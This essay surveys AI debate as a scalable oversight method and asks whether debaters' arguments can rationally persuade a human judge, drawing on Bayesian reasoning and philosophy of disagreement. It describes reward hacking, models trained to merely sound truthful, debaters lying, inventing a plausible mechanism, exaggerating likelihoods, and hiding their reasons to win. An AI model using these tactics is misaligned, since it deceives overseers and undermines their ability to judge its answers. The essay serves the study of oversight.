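# AI debate as a method of oversight, and whether its arguments can rationally persuade a human judge

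## What debate is for and what it asks of a judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the human supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one defends an answer while the other attacks it, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model standing in for a person. The verdict can settle the question, but the method is mainly intended for training, where rewarding the winners of many debates gradually shapes how both systems answer and argue. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Its central claim is that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

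### Training on approval

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour by rewarding answers that a grader likes. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their scores, and further training pushes the model towards answers with high predicted scores. A newer method replaces the people with an AI grader. Either method does little harm while the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. When the grader cannot, a false answer that looks right receives as much reward as a true one, and any trick that makes an answer look better increases the reward. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, conclude that RLHF under those conditions will train models merely to sound truthful.

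How often a grader ends up in that position depends on the task. Irving and his co-authors distinguish tasks a person can demonstrate from tasks she cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. In a third kind of task, she cannot recognise success even with an explanation, because the work is too complex or its flaw too subtle. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give current examples of this third kind, including summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. They studied the problem on mathematics because they needed right answers they could look up. There, a model trained against a weaker AI grader earned rising rewards while its accuracy fell, which is usually called reward hacking.

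Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows that the term's meaning has shifted a little. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it to address a shortage of human attention. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were concerned with a shortage of human ability, since the systems being supervised may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The same paper finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so work on the subject still consists of proofs and experiments.

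One remedy is to have a second AI point out flaws in the first one's work, but the grader then has to judge the criticism, which may also be flawed, as may the reply to it. Irving and his co-authors arrived at debate by extending this exchange, with the two systems answering each other until a person can decide what remains in dispute.

### A debate about a holiday

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" The debaters, Alice and Bob, could be two copies of one AI system. Alice begins by answering Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. The judge is the person taking the holiday, and from these answers alone she would pick Bali because it is warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not considered this, and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only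 two weeks. If Alice can find nothing else that might change the judge's mind, she resigns. Otherwise, the debate continues up to a fixed limit.

The judge reads a transcript of the question, the two answers and the debaters' statements, then picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The verdict determines the debaters' rewards, and whatever one gains the other loses. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge was a model that voted eight times on each exchange, so six votes for Alice gave her a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. After training, a user can ask the system a question and take its opening answer without holding a debate.

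Much of what bears on a question never comes up in a debate. In a debate over whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali, the debaters may not mention that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, or that Hawaii might be better than both. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through concedes that the first answer was wrong. The judge has to decide the whole question from one line of argument, chosen by two parties with opposite interests.

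The judge also brings her own preferences and knowledge to the ruling. She has to be able to say which of two destinations she prefers and accept that a traveller without a passport cannot go to Bali. She has not looked up how long an expedited passport takes, so her only reason to believe Bob is that Alice would have gained by contradicting him but did not. All this is easy for a holiday because the judge and the debaters agree on what counts for or against a trip. Amodei and Irving compare her position to that of a jury listening to expert witnesses, who know far more than the jurors but have to argue in terms the jurors can weigh (*AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's 2018 summary for general readers).

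Harder questions may not allow that. Irving and colleagues worried that an argument might need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They also foresaw arguments that use methods of reasoning unfamiliar to her, such as combining many scattered pieces of weak evidence. To use such a method, a debater must first convince her that it is sound, which they wrote "might prove to be impossible".

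### What to compare a debate with

Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict in eight debates out of ten. This doesn't show that debate helped, because she might have got eight right without it. Experimenters therefore also test direct answering, in which the same judge answers the same questions without any AI arguments. In some experiments, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Testing her again with access to the text gives a rough estimate of the best she could do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used both comparisons in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They would have considered it strong evidence for debate if judges had done significantly better with debate than with direct answering, and even stronger evidence if they had matched judges who had the text.

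Comparing debate with direct answering doesn't show whether the judge needed two AI systems or would have done as well with one. To find out, Michael and his co-authors introduced consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In their version, the consultant is randomly assigned the right or wrong answer and gets twice the space per turn, so that the judge has as much to read as in a debate. They designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a capable source may be lying, the grader cannot tell, and nobody else is there to object. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect the judge of a consultancy, and that reading the model's argument does not by itself settle whether to accept its claim.

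When an AI argues without an opponent, its success in persuading a listener can be very weak evidence that it is right. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 71% of the time when arguing for a false one, over 677 conversations. Human persuaders, in a smaller sample of 178, succeeded less often, at 59% and 34%, but the gap between true and false answers was wider.

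Consultancy has a weakness as a baseline, though. If the consultant is randomly assigned a false answer half the time, a judge who believes everything she hears will be right half the time, and debate can look good merely by improving on that. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 study. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer open consultancy, where the AI defends whatever answer it would have given anyway. Because the consultant isn't made to lie, any advantage debate has over open consultancy comes from the presence of a critic.

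### Debates without a judge

Researchers also use "debate" for a different technique, usually called multi-agent debate. Several models answer a question independently, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and typically choose a final answer by majority vote. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes the two by purpose. Models in a multi-agent debate exchange arguments to improve their joint answer, whereas in debate for oversight a judge uses the arguments to assess answers she may be unable to produce or verify.

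Findings about multi-agent debate are weak evidence about oversight debate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested multi-agent debate on seven standard question sets and found that voting accounted for most of its benefit. With one small model, a single copy averaged 72% accuracy, the best form of discussion among five copies 74%, and a plain vote among five copies with no discussion 77%. They also proved that, in their mathematical model of discussion, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next. The proof applies to agents that update only by counting which answers their peers gave. An oversight debate has one debater on each side, so the judge can't decide by counting and has to go by what the debaters say in support of their answers.

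### Persuasion, manipulation and deference

A debater is rewarded for being believed, so it matters how it persuades the judge. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call persuasion rational when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for herself. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical research and shame the client's body in the same conversation. The difficulty remains even when debaters are strictly honest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes exchanges in which the verdict is correct and the reports are accurate, but a debater still frames the evidence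 in a way that steers the judge to an interpretation it chose for strategic reasons.

The definition also leaves open who decides whether a reason is sound. When a judge has to answer for her verdict, it makes most sense to let her decide, with some protection against her lapses. Rational persuasion, then, means changing someone's belief by giving reasons that support the new belief under standards that person accepts on reflection. The words "on reflection" exclude habits the judge would disown if she noticed them, such as favouring the longer answer. A judge persuaded this way can still be wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a person who has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. Part of an opposing debater's job is to supply such missing facts.

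Deference is believing a claim because of who makes it. It can be sensible, as when a patient trusts a surgeon. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines a strong form of it, on which the output of an AI system with demonstrated reliability and superior knowledge should replace the user's own reasons. Lange argues that the classic objections to such deference are stronger when the authority is an AI, and prefers to count the output as one reason among the user's others. Scalable oversight adds another problem, because demonstrating reliability requires a record of checked answers, and scalable oversight concerns answers that people cannot check. A good record on easier questions might carry over to harder ones, but that claim needs its own support. Deference is also useless inside a debate, because two equally capable systems give the judge opposite answers and she cannot defer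 to both.

People do not always know whether an argument persuaded them or they deferred to its source. The first study in *Just the Facts* (2026) looked at conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories, and 584 participants whose belief had weakened explained what they had found persuasive. Most cited facts, evidence and logic tailored to their case, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise, which is some evidence that they were not merely deferring. Still, a person who accepts a fact from a chatbot without looking it up is deferring about that fact, even if she remembers the argument built on it.

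Julian Michael, who led the 2023 consultancy experiments, addressed the worry about manipulation in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He granted that rewarding debaters for winning might well reward lying. The defence is that the other debater points out the lie and the judge rejects arguments made in bad faith. This works only if the judge can recognise the fault once the other debater has shown it to her.

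### A pattern and a mechanism

Whether she can depends on her standard of evidence, her rule for what supports a claim and how strongly. Careful people can have different standards. Philosophers even disagree about whether a body of evidence always permits only one rational response. Permissivism is the view that it sometimes permits several, and *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* (Simpson, 2017) examines an attempt to defend it by appeal to such standards. An AI system trained on far more data than anyone could read may well weigh evidence differently from its judge.

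Suppose a physician has to judge whether a common blood-pressure drug also slows a certain kidney disease. An AI system has analysed the records of half a million patients. Those taking the drug lost kidney function more slowly, in every age group and at every hospital, and the system estimates a 90% probability that the drug works. The physician's estimate is 20%, because she has seen many such patterns turn out to have other causes, often that doctors had been giving the drug to healthier patients. She would be convinced by a mechanism, an account of what the drug does inside the kidney that would slow the damage. Nobody has such an account, and the system's estimate does not depend on one.

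Suppose two copies of the system debate the question before the physician. Alice presents the pattern, and Bob replies that no one can say how the drug would work. Bob wins, although both copies, asked directly, would give the drug a 90% chance of working. If the verdict is used as a training signal, the system learns to make Bob's argument. Alice might do better next time by inventing a plausible mechanism, which is the kind of reason the physician respects. The physician would then believe something that is probably true because of a fabrication. Bob could rightly expose the fabrication, but her estimate would then return to 20%.

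More records of the same sort would not help much, because the judge would suspect that they had the same fault. Citing the system's past successes amounts to asking her to defer to it, unless she has her own reasons to think those successes bear on this case. It may be a mistake for her to insist on a mechanism, or for the system to do without one. What could such an AI say that should persuade this judge?

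## How an AI's statement can become evidence for a judge

The physician and the AI looked at the same patient records and came away with different beliefs. A little probability theory shows exactly where they part. An observation supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the one probability divided by the other, measures how strong the support is. Bayes' rule describes what a judge should do with it. In its odds form, the rule is:

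odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and odds of 9 to 1 to a probability of 0.9. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose an engineer has to judge whether a bridge has a hidden crack, and she initially thinks the chances are even. Sensors have recorded a faint, irregular vibration, and both she and an AI system have studied the recording. The AI puts the probability of such a vibration at 0.9 if the bridge is cracked and 0.1 if it is sound, a ratio of 9. The engineer puts it at 0.6 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.2, because in her experience sound bridges often vibrate that way. Starting from even odds, the AI arrives at a 0.90 probability of a crack and the engineer at about 0.55. Neither has miscalculated or overlooked a fact, so showing her the recording again will not bring her closer to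 the AI's estimate.

### Borrowing the AI's likelihoods

The engineer can give weight to the AI's figures if she suspects that it knows more about vibrations than she does. Suppose she gives 0.7 credence to the AI's likelihoods being right and 0.3 to her own. The probability of the vibration is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 in a cracked bridge and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22 in a sound one. The ratio is about 3.7, so her credence that the bridge is cracked ends at about 0.79. With only 0.3 credence in the AI's figures, it would have ended at 0.64. Most of the change in her belief therefore comes from her trust in the AI rather than from her own reading of the vibration.

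So much depends on what justifies the 0.7. The AI's assurance that its figures are right can't justify it, because a mistaken or dishonest system would give the same assurance. The best support would be a direct check. If the engineer can find readings from bridges that inspectors know to be sound, and about a tenth of them show the vibration, she should replace her 0.5 with 0.1. A record of the AI's earlier figures for other kinds of reading would also help, provided that the correct figures later became known and that she thinks this bridge resembles those cases. Or the AI might explain why her experience misleads her here, perhaps because it comes from steel bridges and this one is concrete. Philosophers have long asked how far a layperson may rely on an expert whose reasoning she cannot follow, but on any answer the 0.7 needs some support besides the AI's word.

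Some disagreements are much easier to settle this way than others. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) model a decision-maker who must work out which of two features of a case matters. She and the AI may differ because one of them missed a feature (an attention difference) or because they disagree about which feature matters (a comprehension difference). The AI always persuades her when it points out a feature she missed. It resolves a comprehension difference in its favor only if she is sufficiently worse than it is at telling which feature matters. The engineer has missed nothing in the recording, so her disagreement with the AI is a comprehension difference. In the model, she would know how skilled she and the AI are, but a real judge has to find this out and may not readily concede that she is less skilled.

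Li and colleagues also found that an AI can become more persuasive by hiding its reasons. A decision-maker who sees only the recommendation has to consider that the AI may have noticed something she missed, which makes her more willing to follow it. Li and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, since it can lead professionals to accept good advice they would otherwise reject to protect their reputations. In a debate it would be a danger, because a debater rewarded for being believed could gain by keeping its reasons vague.

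### What an opponent adds

In a debate, the engineer hears from two copies of the system, Alice and Bob. Alice is rewarded for convincing the engineer that the bridge is cracked, so she would quote a ratio of 9 even if the system's own estimate was far from that. Bob is rewarded for convincing the engineer that the bridge is not cracked, so he would quote a ratio of 1. A statement that a debater would make whether it was true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence. Even a persuasive argument is weak evidence when nobody answers it. The AI persuaders in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* succeeded nearly as often with false answers as with true ones, so being convinced by one gave a listener a likelihood ratio of only 1.14 in favor of its answer.

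The engineer learns more from whether Alice's claim survives Bob's attempt to refute it. Suppose Bob never refutes a true claim and refutes a false one with probability r. A true claim then survives with probability 1 and a false claim with probability 1 − r, so survival has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − r). If r is 0.8, the ratio is 5, and the engineer's probability that the claim is true rises from 0.5 to 0.83. If r is 0.2, the ratio is 1.25 and her probability rises only to 0.56, about the same as after her own reading of the vibration.

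This calculation doesn't use the AI's 0.9 and 0.1, so the engineer can go on thinking that the vibration means very little. She does have to recognise a successful rebuttal from Bob, such as a maintenance log that traces the vibration to a loose sensor, and she needs a rough idea of how often he would find one if the claim were false. If she also counts the vibration, at her own ratio of 1.2, the odds come to 6 to 1 and the probability to 0.86, which is higher than she reached by giving 0.7 credence to the AI's likelihoods. She can multiply the two ratios only if false claims backed by such a vibration are as easy for Bob to rebut as other false claims.

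A high r is hard to achieve because Bob has to find the flaw and the judge has to recognise it. If Bob finds the flaw in nine false claims out of ten and the judge recognises half of those flaws when he points them out, r is 0.45 and the ratio is about 1.8. Making Bob more capable would not help much, because r cannot exceed 0.5, or the ratio 2, if the judge recognises only half the flaws. r is also lower when arguments contain a flaw that neither debater can locate with feasible effort. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Experimenters can estimate r by planting false claims in debates and counting how many the opponent defeats, but the estimate may not hold for questions that nobody can check.

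True claims may not always survive, either. If Bob defeats true claims with probability q, the likelihood ratio for survival is (1 − q)/(1 − r). When q equals r, he defeats true and false claims equally often, so survival is not evidence of truth. This happened to the physician, because Bob can point to the missing mechanism whether or not the drug works. She would learn more if she decided in advance not to count a missing mechanism as a rebuttal, and asked Bob to show the fault she suspects, that doctors gave the drug to healthier patients. If Bob could expose false claims of this sort 80% of the time and never defeated a true one, the claim's survival would raise her estimate from 20% to about 56%. She would have to stop insisting on a mechanism, but she could do this without adopting the AI's way of interpreting the records.

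### Honest parties with the same prior

Economists and computer scientists have studied when an exchange of opinions should bring two people to the same belief. The best-known result is from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors (probabilities before seeing any evidence) and their later probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those later probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and neither knows what kind of evidence the other has.

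The theorem requires behavior that is rare in real conversations. Aaronson gives an example in *The Complexity of Agreement*. One person puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and a second replies that it is 90%. If they share a prior and are honest and rational, the second person should expect her reply to move the first person's estimate to 90%, on average.

The engineer and the AI do not satisfy the theorem's assumption of a common prior, although both began at 0.5. A prior in Aumann's sense covers every possible state of the world, including what the sensors record, so it determines how strongly each observation counts. Before the recording, the AI gave a probability of 0.45 to the bridge being cracked and vibrating in this way, and the engineer gave that combination 0.30. Because their likelihoods differ, their priors differ too, and Aumann's result does not apply.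 They can keep announcing 0.90 and 0.55 to each other, each fully aware of the other's figure, without either being irrational.

Aaronson proved that the length of the conversation needed for agreement does not explain persistent disagreement, although he had expected to find that it did. Two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their current estimates will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. Agreement within 0.1 with probability 0.9 therefore takes at most 1,000 messages, however much either person knows. The reason is roughly that, while a gap larger than ε is still likely, each announcement moves the listener's estimate by about ε. The estimates behave like a random walk between 0 and 1, which reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps. Computing the estimates takes much more work, which does not grow with the amount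 the parties know but is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), or about a billion for the same accuracy.

Because of these results, Aaronson looked for the source of disagreement in the priors themselves, and called the common-prior assumption "fundamentally misguided" as an idealisation for explaining disagreement. The proofs also don't show that people who agree are right. Two people who ignored their evidence and both answered 0.5 would agree at once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which reaching agreement also makes the parties accurate, roughly that each party's information is less useful to someone who already has the other's. That result also assumes that both parties interpret information in the same way.

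Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a common prior and recalculates how many messages are needed. For two parties and one task, the bound is of the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of states the task can be in. Unlike Aaronson's bound, this one grows with the size of the problem. D doubles with every additional yes-or-no feature, so thirty features give about a billion states. The parties also have to be willing to construct a common prior as they go. An engineer who has good reasons for her 0.5 may see no reason to give it up for the sake of agreement. The bound describes how many messages two cooperative parties would need to agree, but it doesn't settle whether she ought to agree.

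More evidence might not settle the matter either. Twelve independent vibrations of this kind would bring the engineer's probability to 0.90 even at her own ratio of 1.2, if she were sure of that ratio. People who are certain how their signals arise will normally come to agree once they share enough data. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz showed that an arbitrarily small uncertainty about how the signals arise can prevent agreement, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains. One party may take a long run of readings as strong evidence about the bridge, while the other takes the same run as a sign that the readings have nothing to do with cracks. The two can then still disagree after seeing unlimited data together.

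### Interested parties with evidence to show

Unlike the honest parties in these theorems, debaters want to win. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines people who try to influence a decision-maker by giving her verifiable information. They can withhold an inspection report, for example, but cannot forge one. If the decision-maker knows which facts matter and what each party wants, and reasons well about their motives, she may not need competing parties, because she can treat a missing report as a bad sign. If she is poorly informed or unsophisticated, competition is not generally enough to bring out everything relevant. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking.

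Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure, which is that in every possible state of the world, some party must want that state to be known. A debate seems to meet this condition by design, since Alice gains if the engineer learns of a crack and Bob gains if she learns that there is none. In consultancy, the judge has only one source and must be suspicious of what it leaves out, which is hard to do. In laboratory experiments by Jin (2015), people with private information disclosed what was favourable and tended to withhold the rest, and the recipients were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they had repeated feedback. This is a good argument for debate over consultancy wherever the evidence can be verified.

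When the judge and the AI assign different likelihoods to the same evidence, the debaters still disclose much of it, but the facts may not lead the judge to the right answer. Any single fact that would change the engineer's estimate by her own standard helps one of the debaters, who therefore has a reason to present it. Even with every recording and report, though, she multiplies the odds by 1.2 where the AI multiplies them by 9. A fact that the AI considers decisive and she considers irrelevant may never come up, since neither debater would gain by mentioning it. Milgrom and Roberts' result thus applies best to an information gap, in which the debaters have seen material that the judge has not. It applies less well to the physician, who already has the half-million records and needs to work out what they show.

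*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches a similar kind of guarantee in a different way, for a user talking to several AIs with different goals. If her goals are close to some weighted average of theirs, competition among them can serve her about as well as a perfectly aligned AI would. A market with many varied AI products might meet this condition, but two debaters rewarded only for winning do not, because no weighted average of "rule for Alice" and "rule for Bob" amounts to "rule for whoever is right". The AIs and the user in this work also differ in their goals and information, which is separate from how they weigh evidence.

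### Persuaders who supply the interpretation

The engineer had her own likelihoods, drawn from experience. A judge who has none, or is unsure of hers, may take them from the party trying to persuade her. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies a persuader who cannot change the data but can propose an interpretation of them by supplying the likelihoods. The listener adopts either this interpretation or her own default, whichever makes the observed data more probable given her prior.

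Their main example is an investor looking at an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. If one fixed success rate applies to all the companies, and the investor initially considered every rate equally likely, the next company has a 57% chance of success. A persuader tells her that something changed after the two failures and only the last three companies count, which raises the chance to 80%. This story also fits the results better, because the actual sequence has a probability of 8.3% under it, compared with 1.7% under the fixed rate. By the rule, the investor adopts the persuader's story even if the success rate never changed.

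Such a persuader's influence is limited, because an interpretation that makes the data likely cannot also make them very informative. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that a persuader can raise the probability of a claim to at most its prior probability divided by the probability that the listener's default interpretation gave to the data. The engineer's own figures give the vibration an overall probability of 0.55, halfway between 0.6 and 0.5, so no persuader can raise her probability for the claim from its prior of 0.5 to more than 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91.

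In the bridge example, this rule can lead the engineer to reject an honest account and accept a false one. Suppose the AI's figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are correct. They give the vibration an overall probability of 0.50, which fits slightly worse than the engineer's 0.55, so she rejects them and keeps her original estimate. If the AI exaggerates and says that a cracked bridge always vibrates like this, the overall probability rises to 0.55. That ties with her own figures, and the model resolves ties in the persuader's favor. She therefore accepts the exaggerated account, and her estimate that the bridge is cracked becomes 0.91.

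Adding an opponent does not fix this. Bob can reply that every bridge vibrates like that in cold weather, cracked or not. His account makes the vibration certain, so no rival account can fit better, and the engineer returns to 0.5. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show more generally that with two or more persuaders and a listener open to any interpretation, there is always an equilibrium (where no persuader gains by switching stories) that leaves the listener at her prior. Adding more persuaders can even destroy an equilibrium in which she believed the truth. The physician's suspicion about healthier patients, like Bob's reply, accounts for the whole pattern and leaves her estimate unchanged. It may also be correct, but she cannot tell that from how well it fits the records.

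Of the four classic results, this one applies most directly to the physician and the engineer, because it starts from a difference in likelihoods. It assumes a rather credulous listener, who cannot think of interpretations herself and does not allow for the persuader having chosen a story after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold qualitatively if she is more suspicious of biased persuaders, or averages over interpretations instead of choosing one. The size of the effect can still change a good deal. If the engineer keeps giving 0.7 credence to the AI's figures and 0.3 to her own, the exaggeration moves her only from 0.79 to 0.80.

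*The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) models a stricter rule for accepting interpretations. A persuader offers an interpretation before the news arrives, and the decision-maker adopts it only if it doesn't change how likely she thinks each piece of news is. An engineer who followed this rule would reject Bob's story about cold weather, because it makes certain something she had given a probability of 0.55. She would still accept Alice's exaggeration, because it keeps the overall probability at exactly 0.55.

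Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that more data restrict a persuader when the data have only one acceptable reading, but give the persuader more freedom when they are open to interpretation. The engineer would therefore benefit from turning the dispute about one ambiguous vibration into questions with plain answers. Alice asserts that cracked bridges always vibrate like this, so Bob has every reason to look for a cracked bridge that did not, which would prove her wrong. Alice can likewise search for bridges that stayed still in the cold. The engineer could recognise either find as a rebuttal without changing her mind about what the original vibration meant, as long as she and both debaters accept that other bridges are a fair test of this one.

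## When judge and AI disagree about what counts as evidence

Evidence from other bridges can settle the engineer's dispute because she, Alice and Bob all accept it as a fair test. The physician's case is harder because she and the AI system have yet to agree on any test. She wants to see a mechanism, which the system doesn't require. Can anyone settle such a dispute by giving reasons?

### Disagreements without common ground

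In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, Fogelin (2005) argued that some disagreements cannot be resolved by argument. In one of his examples, a driver says he is taking a certain road so that he can pick up the fish last, and someone objects that he should go to the supermarket last or the ice cream will melt. Each remark counts as a reason because both people know the local roads and want fresh fish and frozen ice cream, although neither says so. People also need shared procedures for settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples can look it up, but the record book won't help persuade someone who distrusts record books in general.

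Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between background commitments of this kind. The two sides can be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, and can agree on all the ordinary facts. In one of his examples, affirmative action quotas, opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. Statistics about past discrimination can't settle which assumption is right. Fogelin doubts that stating the assumptions openly and arguing about them would work either, because behind each one he finds "a whole system of mutually supporting propositions", much of which the other side does not share.

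Fogelin concludes that people in such a dispute cannot argue at all. He points out that even calling opponents pig-headed implies that they already accept the reasons they are ignoring. He takes the idea from Wittgenstein, who imagined meeting people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. Wittgenstein wrote that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", but he was thinking of missionaries and their converts, so he did not mean anything like rational persuasion.

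If the physician's dispute is deep in this sense, Alice could change the physician's mind but could not give her reasons to change it. Fogelin says, however, that argument becomes impossible only to the extent that shared ground is missing, and he does not think deep disagreements are common. His main examples are also moral, but whether the drug slows the disease is a question of fact.

Factual questions can raise the same difficulty. *The Problem of Deep Disagreement* uses the term "deep disagreement" for cases where people disagree about some facts and about how best to get evidence of them, and have no independent way to decide which method is better. *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust* (Barker, 2023) gives an example. Connie believes that Covid-19 was created in a laboratory, and Tessa believes that it was not. Connie's rule is to prefer explanations in which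 somebody intended the event. Tessa has no such preference and goes by what most scientists say. Each applies her own rule competently and may not realise that the other uses a different one. A judge and an AI could be in the same position, and could debate the facts for many rounds without addressing their disagreement about how to get evidence.

Melchior proposes abandoning the notion of deep disagreement, arguing that philosophers invented the term and then debated its true meaning as if it were an everyday concept. The label matters little to the physician, who needs to know whether she and the system agree on enough to settle this question.

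### Defending a standard by that standard

Suppose the physician asks why she should trust a pattern that nobody can explain. Alice answers that patterns as strong as this one have nearly always proved correct. If Alice knows this only from further patterns in patient records, her argument is epistemically circular, because it defends a source of belief with premises from that same source. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) examines the problem for sense perception. Someone could infer that her eyesight is reliable from the many times she seemed to see something and it was really there, but she only knows it was there because she saw it.

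The philosopher William Alston, whose view Lynch and Silva discuss, thought that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. A person can know that there is a cup in front of her without first proving that perception is reliable. If so, her list of successes contains knowledge, and she may generalise from it. Alston granted that the argument does not help anyone who doubts perception and wants to find out whether it is reliable.

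Lynch and Silva make the limitation precise by defining giving someone a reason. One person gives another a reason only if the recipient, reasoning consistently from her own principles, would recognise it as one. Rational persuasion needs such reasons, and a circular argument cannot give them to a person who doubts the source, even if the source is excellent.

Their example is Susan, who believes what she sees, and Sally, who concludes from every experience that she is living in a simulation. When Sally looks at a lake, she believes there is no lake, but she always acts as if there were one and so comes to no harm. Susan and Sally can each compile a perfect record for their own way of forming beliefs, so the argument can't distinguish a reliable method from an unreliable one. Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame Susan for becoming less confident once she noticed this.

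The physician may defend her standard by saying that most patterns without a mechanism turn out to be spurious. But if she called them spurious because nobody found a mechanism, her argument is also circular. The problem is most serious for sources of evidence as basic as perception, because every possible defence of them is circular. Other kinds of evidence bear on patient records and mechanisms, so neither is basic in this way.

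### What the two sides still share

Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, argues that two sides always have something in common to reason from. He accepts Wittgenstein's view that all reasoning depends on "hinges", commitments so basic that people hold them without reasons, such as that they have hands. But someone whose hinges differed completely from ours would be unintelligible to us, so people who can disagree at all must share many of them. Arguing directly against a hinge is usually futile, so Pritchard recommends approaching it "side-on", using shared beliefs to change the other person's wider beliefs, on which her particular hinges depend. This is slow, and either side may change its mind.

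The physician and the AI could apply this approach to their standards of evidence. Suppose records once showed equally strong patterns for fifty other drugs, all without a known mechanism, and randomised trials, which assign the drug by chance, later confirmed forty of them. The physician accepts such trials, so by her own standards she now has a reason to give unexplained patterns more weight. If the trials had confirmed only five, the AI's estimate of 90% would look far too high. She might object that researchers run trials only on the most promising patterns, or that kidney disease is a special case. She and the AI would have to settle such objections before looking at the results, because otherwise the losing side could always find one.

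Pritchard shows at most that some common ground exists, not that any of it bears on the question. An AI that writes fluent English may share many beliefs with the physician about hospitals and hands, yet the two may have no agreed test for this drug. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, makes the similar point that people can argue only from common ground they can find and use.

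Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, thinks, contrary to Fogelin, that shared assumptions emerge from argument rather than having to precede it. People who argue about fundamentals find unsuspected weaknesses in their own views and strengths in the other side's, so Lugg expects some disputes that nobody can resolve today to become resolvable later. That is plausible for a dispute among philosophers that goes on for decades. But a judge in an AI debate has to rule at the end of a transcript, and if she rules before common ground has emerged, training will reward whichever debater suited the standard she started with.

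She could also decline to rule. Henderson discusses a reply to Fogelin by Richard Feldman, who holds that when neither side can support its basic assumptions better than the other, both should suspend judgment. That would end the disagreement, but Henderson objects that it is a very thin kind of resolution, since the parties have gained no shared view on the matter in dispute. Declining to rule may also be impossible in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a doctor who can suspend judgment on whether surgery is the best option but still has to treat the patient. If the doctor keeps investigating, she has in effect chosen not to operate.

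Another possibility is that the judge and the AI share rules of argument instead of beliefs. Henderson cites Dana Phillips's view that this can be enough. Henderson also cites Manfred Kraus on an ancient practice of the sophists, who set opposing cases side by side for an audience even when the cases had little in common. AI debate has the same structure, because Alice and Bob don't have to convince each other. Henderson asks whether such techniques count as rational argument or only as persuasion. In AI debate, that depends on whether the judge can assess what she hears by her own standards.

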